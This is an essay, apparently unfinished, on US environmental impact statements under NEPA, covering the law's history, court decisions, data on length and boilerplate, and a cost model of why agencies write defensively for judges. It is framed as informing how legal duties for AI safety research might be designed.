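# Environmental impact statements, defensive paperwork, and what they suggest for required AI safety research

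## What is an environmental impact statement, and what was it meant to do?

An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a study that a United States federal agency must write before it carries out, funds or permits an action likely to affect the environment significantly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, created this requirement. In the statement, the agency describes the action's probable environmental effects, the harm it could not avoid, and the alternatives to the action. The agency may then choose any of the options, including the most damaging one, as long as it has studied the damage first.

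People who design legal duties for AI developers look at this record because they face a similar choice. They can require a result, such as a safe system, or they can require research and analysis and hope that better decisions follow. The United States has used the second approach on its own agencies for more than half a century, with courts enforcing it, so there is now a good deal of evidence about what organisations write when the law makes them study the harm they may do.

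### The text, and the reason for it

NEPA is a short law. Section 101 declares a policy: the federal government is to use "all practicable means" to let people and nature exist in "productive harmony". Few people could object to that, and an official would have to try hard to violate it. The work is in section 102(2)(C). As the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* now has it, an agency that proposes legislation or another "major" federal action with significant environmental effects must include a "detailed statement" on five matters:

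- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects;
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if the action went ahead;
- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including taking no action;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

The agency must consult other agencies with relevant expertise, make the statement and their comments public, and send both with the proposal through its own internal review. Congress reworded the list in 2023. The 1970 version required the statement to cover "the environmental impact of the proposed action" and "alternatives", and did not mention foreseeability or feasibility, so the present duty is somewhat narrower.

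This clause was added after the bill was introduced. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) writes in *National Environmental Policy Act* that the version Senators Henry Jackson and Ted Stevens introduced in February 1969 authorised a research programme on environmental problems and created an advisory body, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). At a hearing that April, Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University, told the senators that a "mere statement of desirable outcomes" would not be enough and that the law needed something "firm, clear, and operational", according to testimony reproduced by the Federal Highway Administration. He called this an "action-forcing" measure. Caldwell often gets the credit for the idea, though according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, the committee's staff had already been thinking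 along the same lines. Jackson agreed that without such a measure the bill's lofty declarations would remain only declarations. The House bill had no equivalent, but the conference committee kept the Senate's clause and added that agencies must comply "to the fullest extent possible".

The sponsors worried about how agencies understood their jobs. An agency created to build roads or license reactors had little reason to consider anything else, and some claimed they had no legal power to. The statement was supposed to remove that excuse. An official who has to describe the damage and the alternatives in writing, for other agencies and the public to read, has to find out about the damage and may then reconsider. Nobody in 1969 wanted the document for its own sake, but within about three years Caldwell was complaining that overemphasis on one of the Act's means was crowding out its ends.

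### One project, from application to lawsuit

Suppose a company wants to build a large solar plant on federal desert land in Nevada. It needs permission from the Bureau of Land Management, and that permission is a federal action, so NEPA applies. NEPA usually would not apply if the plant were on private land and involved no federal money or permit. Most solar plants are not subject to NEPA, since about 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-emission energy.

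The Bureau first chooses the level of review. If the action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect, the Bureau applies a categorical exclusion and finishes in days or weeks. Funding for research on farming beneath solar panels might qualify, but a solar plant covering thousands of acres would not. Otherwise, if the Bureau expects no significant effects or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment (EA) within a year. Most assessments end in a "finding of no significant impact", often because the applicant has agreed to measures that keep the effects from being significant. If the Bureau expects significant effects, it must write a full EIS within two years, or three for unusually complex cases.

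The EIS begins with scoping, which determines the effects and alternatives the study will examine. The Bureau announces its intention and invites other agencies, tribes, local governments and residents to raise concerns, such as tortoise habitat or groundwater, and to suggest alternatives, such as a layout that would spare a dry wash. It then publishes a draft and takes comments. The Environmental Protection Agency is also required by law to review and comment on every EIS. The Bureau then revises the draft, answers the comments, issues the final statement, and signs a record of decision that explains which option it chose and on what conditions. In Zapatka and Landau's data, the median solar EIS took 21 months, compared with 33 months for low-carbon energy projects as a whole. Before the statutory deadlines existed, the median across the whole government was three and a half years from start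 to decision, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* (2020).

An opponent may still sue. NEPA itself creates no right to sue, so challengers use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review federal agencies. In hard-look review, the judge checks whether the agency seriously considered the relevant effects, regardless of what it then decided. If it did not, the judge can send the decision back for more work (a remand) and can block the project until the agency has done it.

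Very few actions go through the whole process and reach an EIS. Of roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews that Zapatka and Landau examined, 91% were categorical exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, the two agencies with the most complete records. Coverage of several other important agencies is thin, so the 91% does not describe the whole government. But CEQ's estimates from 2020 show a similar pattern, with about 100,000 categorical exclusions, 10,000 EAs and 176 EISs a year, or roughly one EIS for every 600 actions. These numbers are rough. *Making the Connection*, a 2010 article by Boling, then a senior lawyer at CEQ, cites a 1993 survey that found 50,000 EAs a year, five times the later estimate.

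A count of actions also gives a research grant the same weight as an interstate highway. Many exclusions cover routine office work or small grants, while Boling notes that EISs are concentrated in federal land management, water projects and transport. In the solar data, too, larger plants tended to get more extensive reviews. The argument over impact statements therefore concerns a tiny share of federal actions, but that share includes many of the largest.

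### How the duty became enforceable, and how it stayed procedural

NEPA's 1970 text left open who would check the agencies' work until a federal appeals court in Washington settled the question in July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Commission, which then licensed nuclear plants, had written its own rules for complying with NEPA. Under these rules, the company applying for a permit filed an environmental report, the Commission's staff turned it into a draft statement, other agencies and the public commented, and the staff wrote a final version. These documents went with the application to a licensing board, which would ignore them unless someone raised an environmental issue at the hearing.

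A citizens' group challenged the rules and won. In an opinion that Representative John Dingell had printed in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright ridiculed the idea that a statement could "accompany" a proposal by passing "unopened" from desk to desk. Wright would not let the Commission wait for outsiders to object, because he thought it unrealistic to expect that someone with the necessary information, energy and money would always do so. He also ruled that the Commission could not simply accept another agency's certificate that a plant met water-quality standards. A plant can meet every standard and still do damage, he reasoned, and only the agency granting the licence can weigh that damage against the plant's benefits. The Commission had until recently considered only radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), and now had to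 work out a broad range of ordinary environmental consequences for each plant.

The law still follows Wright's distinction between the goals in section 101 and the procedures in section 102. He held that the goals leave agencies room for judgement, while the procedures create "judicially enforceable duties". A court had to reverse an agency's decision if the agency had not honestly weighed the environmental costs case by case. If it had, the court probably could not overturn the result unless the balance was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight.

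That "unless" gave judges limited room to review the substance of a decision, and the Supreme Court took most of it away. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), an appeals court had wanted environmental concerns to outweigh concerns about delay in choosing a site for low-income housing in Manhattan. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the housing department was free to choose the site once it had considered the environmental consequences. The Court went further in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer, and the appeals court had faulted it for lacking a complete plan to limit the harm. The justices held unanimously that NEPA requires no such plan and prohibits "uninformed" agency action, not "unwise" action. The agency had to discuss possible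 mitigation, but it could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, may forbid a particular harm outright. Under NEPA alone, someone who wants to protect the deer has to argue that the agency described the project's effects on them inadequately. This gives the statement a second use, which Wright had already noticed in 1971. He expected it to help the agency decide and to provide evidence that the required process had taken place. An official choosing between two layouts for a ski resort needs a different document from a judge checking whether anyone considered the deer.

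### The law since 2025

The statute remains and courts can still enforce it, but the regulations that bound all agencies are gone. President Carter ordered CEQ to write them in 1977, partly to cut paperwork and the "accumulation of extraneous background data", so the complaint about bulk is nearly as old as the Act. CEQ issued the regulations in 1978, and for over four decades they set most of the sequence that the solar plant above followed.

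Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that in November 2024 a panel of the same Washington appeals court concluded, in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, that CEQ never had the authority to bind other agencies. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order. CEQ removed its regulations through an interim rule that took effect on April 11, 2025, and made the removal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on January 8. It had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

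Agencies now follow their own procedures, which many of them, including the Departments of Energy, Defense, the Interior and Transportation, rewrote in mid-2025. The three levels of review remain because Congress put them into the statute in 2023, along with page limits and deadlines. The steps in between have become less certain. Zapatka and Landau report that agencies have recently loosened their requirements for receiving and acting on public and tribal input. The courts have also become more lenient because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable choices about their studies. More changes may follow. The House had passed a further reform bill by the time of a January 2026 hearing, but the Senate had not yet acted (Carbon Capture Coalition, *EPW Committee Hearing Summary*, 2026).

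### Three charges that need separate evidence

Critics of impact statements tend to make three claims at once, about length, motive and influence. In 2020, for example, the Council on Environmental Quality said that agencies faced with litigation risk had produced "voluminous studies" well beyond the point where decision-makers got useful information from them. Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two were false.

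The claim that the statements are too long is the easiest to test, at least in part, because anyone can count pages. But a page count needs a standard for comparison, and a plan for a whole river basin may deserve more pages than a new car park. We also can't tell from the count why the pages are there.

The charge that agencies write defensively is about their motive. An agency writes defensively when it includes analysis because an opponent could attack its absence, whether or not the analysis helps anyone decide. Evidence for this would come from the people who write the statements, or from comparing agencies that expect to be sued with agencies that do not. Length is a poor proxy, because ten pages of boilerplate covering every topic that a plaintiff has ever raised are as defensive as a thousand pages.

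Critics also charge that preparing an EIS doesn't change what agencies decide. This is hard to test because we can't easily observe what an agency would have done without the study. Some changes probably come early, when an engineer realises that a route will look terrible in print and moves it, and the old route may not appear in the final statement. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from how concise or legalistic an EIS is whether the process saved a wetland or the agency had made its decision a year before.

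## How long have the statements become, and have page limits shortened them?

The fullest official counts cover only 2013 to 2018. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fact Sheet* of July 2019, draft statements for 568 actions from 2013 to 2017 averaged 586 pages, with a median of 403, and the final versions averaged 669. The Council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) adds a year and brings the sample to 656 actions. Final statements in this larger sample averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. A quarter had 286 pages or fewer, and a quarter had 748 or more. These figures exclude appendices. The drop from 669 to 661 is not evidence of a trend, since the two samples are mostly the same documents.

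The average is well above the median because a few statements are very long. Four of them, averaging 5,654 pages, came from the First Responder Network Authority, the body behind a national broadband network for emergency services. Without those four, the average for the whole government would fall to about 630 pages. The 3,600-page statement on the Uinta Basin Railway, the project in the *Seven County* case, is also atypical. It is more than twice as long as the average final statement, even when the average includes appendices.

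### Measured against the 1978 guideline

Under *Part 1502--Environmental Impact Statement* of CEQ's 1978 regulations, the text of a final EIS "shall normally be less than 150 pages", or less than 300 for proposals of unusual scope or complexity. Of the 656 final statements, 7% had 150 pages or fewer, and 27% had 300 or fewer.

This comparison overstates how far agencies exceeded the guideline. The guideline applied to four sections: the purpose and need for the action, the alternatives, the affected environment and the environmental consequences. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also counted cover sheets, summaries, tables of contents, lists of preparers, and any public comments and agency replies that were not in an appendix. CEQ separated the text from this supporting material only for 2018, when the text averaged 489 pages and the rest 178. Counting only the text, 19% of statements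 met the 150-page guideline and 51% were within the 300-page limit that CEQ had meant for unusual cases.

The count can also understate a statement's length. When a draft needs only minor corrections, an agency may publish a list of changes, called an errata sheet, instead of revising the draft. CEQ found 20 of these among the earlier statements and recorded each sheet's own length, 152 pages on average, as the length of the final EIS. Some of the roughly 46 statements that appear to meet the 150-page guideline are therefore probably errata sheets for much longer drafts.

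### Agencies differ, and long documents are not always slow ones

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) gives preparation times for 1,276 statements, measured from the agency's notice that it would prepare an EIS to its final decision. The average was 4.5 years and the median 3.5. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6. On average, producing a draft took 58% of the time, turning it into a final statement took 32%, and reaching a decision took 9%. The table shows these times beside the page counts for some of the agencies. The page counts start in 2013 and the times in 2010, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same statements.

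| Agency | Final statements counted for length | Average pages | Median pages | Average years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Service | 161 | 486 | 365 | 3.3 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 72 | 935 | 840 | 4.4 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 61 | 740 | 544 | 6.0 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 52 | 742 | 437 | 7.4 |
| National Park Service | 47 | 419 | 330 | 6.6 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 25 | 560 | 479 | 2.7 |
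| Navy | 16 | 1,069 | 808 | 4.1 |
| First Responder Network Authority | 4 | 5,654 | 5,886 | 2.9 |

There is little sign here that longer statements take longer to prepare. The Park Service writes some of the shortest and takes more than six years to finish them, while the First Responder Network Authority finished its thousands of pages in about three. Shortening the documents may therefore save little time. The times are rough because CEQ did not subtract periods when an agency or applicant had suspended work, and some agencies do a lot of preparation before they publish the notice from which the time is counted. Preparation times have long varied widely. For 2,095 final statements from 1998 to 2006, deWitt found a range of 51 days to 18.4 years.

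### Have the statements grown?

Most people who write about NEPA assume that the statements have grown. They may well be right, but there seem to be no page counts from the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s to compare with CEQ's.

Most of the surviving evidence from those decades is complaints about the documents. President Carter wanted less paperwork in 1977. Twenty years later, participants from federal agencies, academia, business and the public said in a review by the Council on Environmental Quality, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), that the documents were too long and technical for many people to use. Mattern (2009), in *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents*, writes that this review cited clear evidence of documents growing longer each year, but he gives no page counts. Two practitioners observed in a conference paper, *Achieving the 150-page environmental impact statement (and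 the 15-page environmental assessment)*, that agencies rarely met the page limits. This shows that the documents were too long by the Council's standard, but not whether they were getting longer.

Very few academic studies have looked at length in any detail, according to *Does size matter?*, a study of 49 Brazilian impact statements. In Brazil, length varied with the sector and size of the project. Historical comparisons therefore need care, because statements would be longer in a decade with more big projects even if agencies wrote them the same way. The official American count has also stopped. In July 2026, the newest report on the Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Length Report* page was still the one from 2020. Statements in the 2010s were far longer than the council had hoped in 1978, but we don't know how much longer they were than the statements written in 1978.

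### What fills the pages

The core of an EIS describes the affected environment, such as soils, water, wildlife and historic sites, and then analyzes how each alternative would affect it. An agency that compares five alternatives across twenty resources has a hundred combinations to cover, so the statement quickly grows long, even though many of the effects are very small. CEQ recorded only total page counts, so its data do not show how the pages divide between description and analysis.

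Public comments account for most of the growth from draft to final. The average statement gained 86 pages, but the median gained only 33, and 18 statements gained more than 1,000. The Council on Environmental Quality attributes many of the largest jumps to comments and the replies to them. A controversial project's final statement can therefore be much longer than its draft because thousands of people wrote in, even if the agency's own analysis has hardly changed.

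Some long statements also combine two documents. In 1979 the Bureau of Land Management began combining its land-use plans with their impact statements. By the 1997 review it had approved 100 of these combined documents, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) estimated the savings at more than $30 million. This practice is probably part of why the Bureau's median statement is more than twice as long as the Forest Service's. Statements that several agencies share can also grow longer, since each agency needs enough detail for its own decision. CEQ lists possible lawsuits as another influence "in some instances", but it did not measure the effect of any of these factors.

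The appendices, which the 150-page guideline never covered, hold technical studies, descriptions of methods and often the comments. In final statements they averaged 1,042 pages, with a median of 423. Adding the average length of the main text gives about 1,700 pages for a complete final statement, around 61% of them appendix.

The length of the statements matters most if it keeps readers from understanding the project, and some evidence suggests that many readers don't understand it. Mattern describes an experiment in which University of Illinois researchers tested how well environmental documents helped laypeople understand a project. On two measures of understanding, more than 70% of readers did no better than chance, and stronger readers did only slightly better than weaker ones. But length may not be the main cause. Mattern also cites a 2005 survey of people in the transport field, in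 which respondents complained of poor organisation, poor writing and a failure to reach conclusions, as well as excessive length. A badly organised statement of 150 pages could be just as hard to understand.

### How much of the text is boilerplate?

Page counts don't show how much of a statement is boilerplate, so researchers have compared the texts. *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott, 2019), an early conference version of this work, defines boilerplate as standardised blocks of text repeated with minor changes, and says that it contributes to the "ballooning length" of regulatory documents. It adds that reusing text frees staff time for other tasks.

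The finished study reached a more favorable view of the agencies. *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri, 2022) searched 1,015 statements from 22 agencies for passages that closely matched others, in the same statement or a different one. It then tested whether reuse was associated with the agency, the authors, the type of project, the location or the use of a consulting firm. Reuse occurred mainly where there was a clear substantive reason for it, or where two statements shared authors or consultants. The study concluded that agencies largely do not just go through the motions. The underlying data set, Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri's *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), excludes statements that one agency adopted from another. Where two agencies filed nearly identical documents on the same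 project, it includes only the first.

Reuse for substantive reasons is reassuring, since two timber projects in the same forest should describe the forest in much the same way. Reuse by consultants is harder to judge, because a firm that repeats text from project to project could be drawing on accumulated knowledge or acting out of habit. The study examines the circumstances in which agencies reuse text, but it doesn't show whether the reused passages help readers.

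*Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, looks at that last question using 46 large gas pipelines that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved between 1997 and 2019. Most had a full EIS and eight had an EA. The researchers extracted the sentences about landslides from each document and recorded how many miles of each pipeline would cross ground with a high landslide risk. Two documents did not discuss landslides. For every pair among the other 44, the researchers scored the similarity of the wording from 0 to 1, then used a statistical model to estimate how similar the two texts should be, given the pipelines' locations, their risks and the number of sentences.

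About 7% of the pairs were more alike than the model predicted, which is weak evidence of excessive copying. The researchers counted a pair as unusual if its score lay above a range meant to hold 86% of the expected values, and roughly 7% of pairs would score above that range by chance.

The passages themselves are more convincing. The Constitution Pipeline would have crossed no ground at high risk of landslides, while the Mountain Valley Pipeline crosses more than 200 miles of it. Their statements describe the danger in nearly the same sentences, with different place names, mileages and risk ratings. Another pair of projects, one with no high-risk miles and one with more than 80, share a paragraph on how the builder would prevent slope failures. A reader of either statement would think the plan was written for that pipeline. The Mountain Valley statement gives the mileage and contains nothing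 false, but a reader would have to go through several other statements to realise that the figure is exceptionally high. Mountain Valley has since had numerous landslides along its route.

Hileman and colleagues do not accuse the Commission of shirking, and they note that starting from scratch each time would be wasteful. In their data, statements for pipelines on more dangerous ground tended to include more sentences about landslides. Here the amount of text gave readers some idea of the risk, and a strict page limit could have removed that clue while leaving the boilerplate.

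### What happened after Congress set a limit

Congress turned the old guideline into law in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which took effect on June 3, 2023. Excluding appendices, the act limits an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is of "extraordinary complexity", and an EA to 75 pages. CEQ had once suggested 10 to 15 pages for an EA.

Zapatka and Landau compared energy-related statements from before and after the Act. The average EIS fell from 317 pages to 269 (15%), and the median fell from 260 to 212 (18%). EAs stayed about the same length, probably because most were already under the 75-page limit, and 83% of those finished since the Act comply with it. Of the EISs finished since the Act, 32% are within the 150-page limit. Another 33% are within 300 pages, which is allowed only for extraordinarily complex projects, and the remaining 35% exceed even that limit.

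Zapatka and Landau counted pages differently from CEQ. They used a "regulatory page", which is 500 words of body text, excluding citations, maps, graphs and tables, and comes from a CEQ definition that has since lapsed. A statement with 300 pages of text at 400 words each and 100 pages of maps and tables would be 400 pages by CEQ's count but 240 by theirs, because its text comes to 120,000 words. The difference between CEQ's average of 661 pages and their 269 therefore doesn't show that statements have shrunk by more than half. The units differ, and CEQ's figure covers all federal projects while theirs covers only energy projects.

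The change in unit also makes the compliance figures less impressive. The median energy EIS had 260 regulatory pages before the Act, so more than half were already under 300. The share under 300 has since risen to 65%, a smaller improvement than a reader might assume without the earlier figure.

It is also too soon to credit the law with all of the reduction. Zapatka and Landau call the result correlational. The median EIS for low-carbon energy takes 33 months, and their data run only to about the end of 2025, some 31 months after the Act, so agencies had probably begun most of the "after" statements before the limits existed. The effect could be larger once agencies plan for the limits from the start, or part of the drop may have other causes, such as a different mix of projects.

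More seriously, the test leaves out the appendices. An agency that moves a 60-page groundwater study from the body to an appendix has shortened its EIS by 60 pages under the law without deleting a word. Replacing several paragraphs with a table has a similar effect, because tables do not count either. Agencies were used to putting material in appendices long before 2023, so this would be easy for them. To find out whether they are now writing less, someone would have to count the words in the body and appendices together, before and after the Act.

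## Why would an agency write for a judge instead of the decision-maker?

The official who decides on a project usually knows it well from walking the site, attending the meetings and talking to the agency's biologists. *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies* (Stern and Mortimer, 2009) quotes one such official as saying that someone who knows the ground doesn't need 150 to 200 pages. A judge has normally never seen the site and works from the agency's written record, so the judge can't tell whether the agency thought about groundwater unless it wrote that thinking down.

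The judge also has more power over the document than most of its readers. Congress gave no agency the job of enforcing NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, so people have enforced it through lawsuits from the start. Staff who want their project to survive have good reason to think about the judge first, even if they would rather write for their boss or the public.

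### How an omission becomes a page

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) explains why contested statements can grow to thousands of pages. Courts tend to defer to an agency's conclusions on topics it has studied, but they defer much less when it has left out a topic, an effect or an alternative. If a statement predicts that a new road will kill five tortoises a year and the opponents' expert says fifty, a judge will usually leave that argument to the agency. But if the statement never mentions tortoises, the judge needs no expertise to see the gap. Opponents also gain little by complaining that the agency studied too much.

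In an early example, a federal court in Arkansas halted construction of the Gillham Dam in 1971 because the Army Corps of Engineers had not sufficiently assessed the alternatives. The court also held that a statement should include critical analysis from opponents who disagree with the agency's calculations, which is another reason for statements to get longer.

An agency can always find more to study, because any highway has an unlimited number of conceivable alternatives and its effects spread outwards for as long as anyone cares to follow them. Bennon and Wilson found no clear limit in the law. Opponents read the draft and name effects or alternatives that it doesn't cover. If the agency ignores such a comment, the gap will look bad in court because the agency was warned in writing. If it studies the topic, it adds a few pages. Bennon and Wilson call this a game of "cat and mouse" that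 leaves agencies to study everything. They also cite the two practitioners' article on achieving the 150-page statement, which reports that agency lawyers tended to demand more information for the same reason.

If this account is right, statements should have been short before courts began to enforce the law. Early page counts are mostly missing, but some that Bennon and Wilson take from a 1976 book by Richard Liroff suggest that they were. State highway departments drafted 423 statements between June and August 1971, the summer of the *Calvert Cliffs* decision. Most had fewer than 15 pages, and only six had more than 85. The Federal Highway Administration's median final statement from 2013 to 2018 had 437 pages. The comparison is poor, because the 1971 statements were drafts and agencies had not yet settled which projects needed one. Many of the 423 projects might get only an EA or an exclusion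 today. Still, a document of under 15 pages can't have contained much analysis, so some of the later growth was probably what Congress had wanted.

Liroff also reported on an unpublished dissertation, which found that the Corps spent more than twice as much effort on statements for controversial projects as on the others, though controversial projects may do more damage and need more study. Corps districts that opponents had already sued under NEPA also put in significantly more effort than average, which is closer to what one would expect if the writers had a judge in mind.

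### A model of the writer's choice

A model with invented figures illustrates the incentive. Suppose that covering a topic costs the agency c and improves the decision by an amount worth v. Leaving the topic out raises the chance of a remand by p, and a remand costs L in delay and extra work. A writer who cares only about the decision covers the topic when v > c, while a purely defensive writer ignores v and covers it when pL > c.

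Suppose a topic is useful to no one (v = 0), covering it costs $50,000, omitting it raises the chance of a remand by one percentage point, and a remand costs $20 million. Then pL is $200,000, four times the cost of covering the topic, so the agency covers it. It would do so as long as omitting the topic raised the chance of a remand by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

Suppose there are forty such topics, each taking 12 pages. Covering them all costs $2 million and adds 480 pages, more than the median length of a final statement from 2013 to 2018, excluding appendices. None of those pages helps anyone decide, but the agency has a good financial reason to include them. If it left out all forty and the risks were independent, the chance of a remand would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, and the expected loss would be $6.6 million.

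In practice the risks are linked, because all forty depend on whether anyone sues. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit, and each omission then has a 10% chance of losing the case. That is still one percentage point per topic, but omitting all forty now leads to a remand only about 10% of the time. The expected loss falls to just under $2 million, roughly what the forty topics cost to write, so the agency might as well leave them all out. Covering half is worse than covering all or none, because the agency would spend $1 million and still lose most lawsuits, for an expected total of about $2.8 million. One gap can be enough to lose, so an agency that starts protecting itself has a reason to continue until it has covered everything. An interviewee in Stern and Mortimer's study described colleagues seeking "100 percent answer on all of these things", which slowed the work a lot.

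Writers decide what to include based on what they believe p to be. The Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer more to agencies, which should lower the true p, but the forty topics will stay in until agency lawyers trust the change.

The model leaves out the reader's time. Every useless page makes the useful ones harder to find, but this mostly affects the public and the deciding official, so the writer has little reason to consider it. One of Stern and Mortimer's interviewees did consider it, and tried to keep anything the decision-maker didn't need out of the main text because it "dilutes the message".

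A more serious objection to the model is that nobody knows v in advance. An interviewee on a forest restoration project recalled that many members of the public wanted the agency to thin the trees and leave the wood there, with no commercial harvest. Most of the team "just rolled our eyes", but they analysed the idea because so many people were asking for it, and it turned out to be feasible and reasonably effective. Another interviewee described an alternative that seemed outrageous at first but ended up as one of two the official struggled to choose between. Some of the material agencies include under outside pressure is therefore worth having, and they can't always tell which until they have done the work.

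### When defence favours not looking

The same incentive that makes a defensive writer cover too much can also lead the writer to investigate too little when a question is open. If nobody knows how blasting affects the wildlife at a site, someone has to study it, and the study may find harm. NEPA would still let the agency proceed, but the finding may raise further questions that the statement has to cover, and it may help opponents sue under a stricter law such as the Endangered Species Act.

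Let q be the amount that investigating adds to the chance of losing in court, averaged over good and bad answers. The defensive writer now investigates only if (p − q)L > c. Suppose the study would cost $200,000 and improve the decision by $1 million, so a writer serving the decision would commission it. Leaving the question open adds one percentage point to the chance of losing, and investigating it adds two. With L still at $20 million, the study would add $200,000 in expected legal losses on top of its price, so the defensive writer doesn't commission it. The statement might still have ten pages summarizing other people's research on blasting, and a reader might not notice that nobody had tried to answer the question.

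Agencies sometimes behave like this, though it is hard to tell why. In one of Stern and Mortimer's cases, outside groups complained that there was no research on how explosives affect wildlife and wanted the agency to test this at its own site. The agency refused, although the interviewee who described this also said that more baseline information would be really helpful. An agency might refuse for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as reluctance to set off explosives near animals. Money also matters. Another interviewee said that NEPA funding is meant for using existing information, and complained of starting a statement without even a good map of the park.

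The Park Service is a clearer case of an agency avoiding an awkward finding. It distinguishes ordinary impacts from "impairment", which its founding law forbids. Impairment is often the reason a park needs a project, so one would expect the word to appear in the analysis of what happens if the park does nothing. Stern and Mortimer report that staff avoid it there because it would implicate the park's superintendent in negligent management. The staff were protecting a colleague from blame rather than preparing for a judge, but the reader loses the same information.

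From 1978, the old regulations discouraged this by requiring agencies to obtain missing information if it was essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant. In the model, such a rule raises p for the questions that matter most. But it helps only if an outsider can show that the missing information was essential, which is hard to do before anyone has collected it.

### What the staff say

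Stern and Mortimer's study is the most detailed account of how the people who write these documents think about them. The two Virginia Tech researchers, funded by the Forest Service, interviewed 25 federal employees in late 2006 and early 2007: nine from the Bureau of Land Management, eight from the Forest Service, six from the Park Service and two from the Army Corps of Engineers. Most of the interviews concerned nine projects that had recently completed an EIS, three from each agency except the Corps. For each project, they interviewed the deciding official and the leader of the team that prepared the statement. Opponents had sued over three of the nine. The researchers asked open questions and sorted the answers into themes. They chose projects of varied types, and they warn that the results don't represent any agency as a whole.

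When the researchers asked what the NEPA process was for, only 3 of the 23 people who answered named protection from litigation, while 11 named disclosure, 10 public involvement and 7 better decisions. The courts came up much more when people described how they did the work. One interviewee said that staff write assessments "for the 9th Circuit", the federal appeals court that covers most of the western states. Another thought that statements were dense mainly to serve the court. That person's agency had started producing a short, glossy version of its management plans for the public. An official who expected a lawsuit had ordered a complete analysis of one unusual alternative, partly so that he could show a particular judge he had considered it.

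Most of the interviewees saw the EIS as a legal tool. Stern and Mortimer asked some of the deciding officials which parts of an EIS they read, and only one reported reading a whole one. The others mostly read the purpose of the project, the summaries, the details of the preferred option and the wildlife agency's opinion.

Some of the topics they described look much like the useless ones in the model. One team had to estimate the exhaust from chainsaws, wood chippers and pickup trucks, though it couldn't predict the amount with much certainty and the amount didn't matter to the choice. A Park Service employee complained about having to discuss museum collections in every assessment, and said that such requirements could turn 35 pages into 70. Two of the three Park Service statements in Stern and Mortimer's sample discussed museum collections, though none of the three projects affected any.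 The researchers suspected that the requirement existed mainly in the minds of the staff, who may have misread the rules or feared that a judge would notice the omission.

Some interviewees disagreed. One said that making sure the public understood was a prime objective. Another, from the Corps, blamed the documents' length on the agency's own layers of reviewers as well as on environmental groups. Habit may also explain part of what looks like defence, since an official might include a section because the last statement had one, without calculating any risk. Stern and Mortimer refer to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about officials who come to treat a procedure as the goal.

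### Does the caution pay?

*Environmental and social risks* (Mortimer, Stern and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger, online survey of Forest Service project leaders about how they decide between an EA and a full EIS. The answers suggested that the likely significance of the environmental effects mattered less to them than the threat of a lawsuit, how well they thought the document would stand up in court, and the level of public and political interest. Similarly, one person in the earlier interviews advised writing an EIS whenever there was more than a 30% suspicion that someone would sue over an EA.

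Mortimer and colleagues then looked at court decisions and found that EISs did not appear more defensible than EAs. They concluded that the Forest Service might be spending money and time on protection it wasn't getting. In the model's terms, staff had overestimated p. The court data can't quite prove this, because project leaders choose an EIS when they expect determined opponents. If EISs do equally well against stronger challenges, they may provide some protection. Measuring it would require comparing projects that faced similar opposition but got different documents.

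Apart from any concern about the courts, an agency may also prefer an EIS to an EA because an EIS lets it admit to serious damage and still go ahead. Several of Stern and Mortimer's interviewees made this point, and one said that "you can pave over paradise with a NEPA document".

Fear of lawsuits seems widespread in the Forest Service, even though the full title of *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) describes the agency's NEPA work as "rarely litigated". Bennon and Wilson cite a later review of the agency's regional round tables, in which concern about litigation featured prominently in every region. The two findings are compatible because, in the model, a 1% risk is enough to justify covering a useless topic if losing costs $20 million.

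### An agency has more than one author

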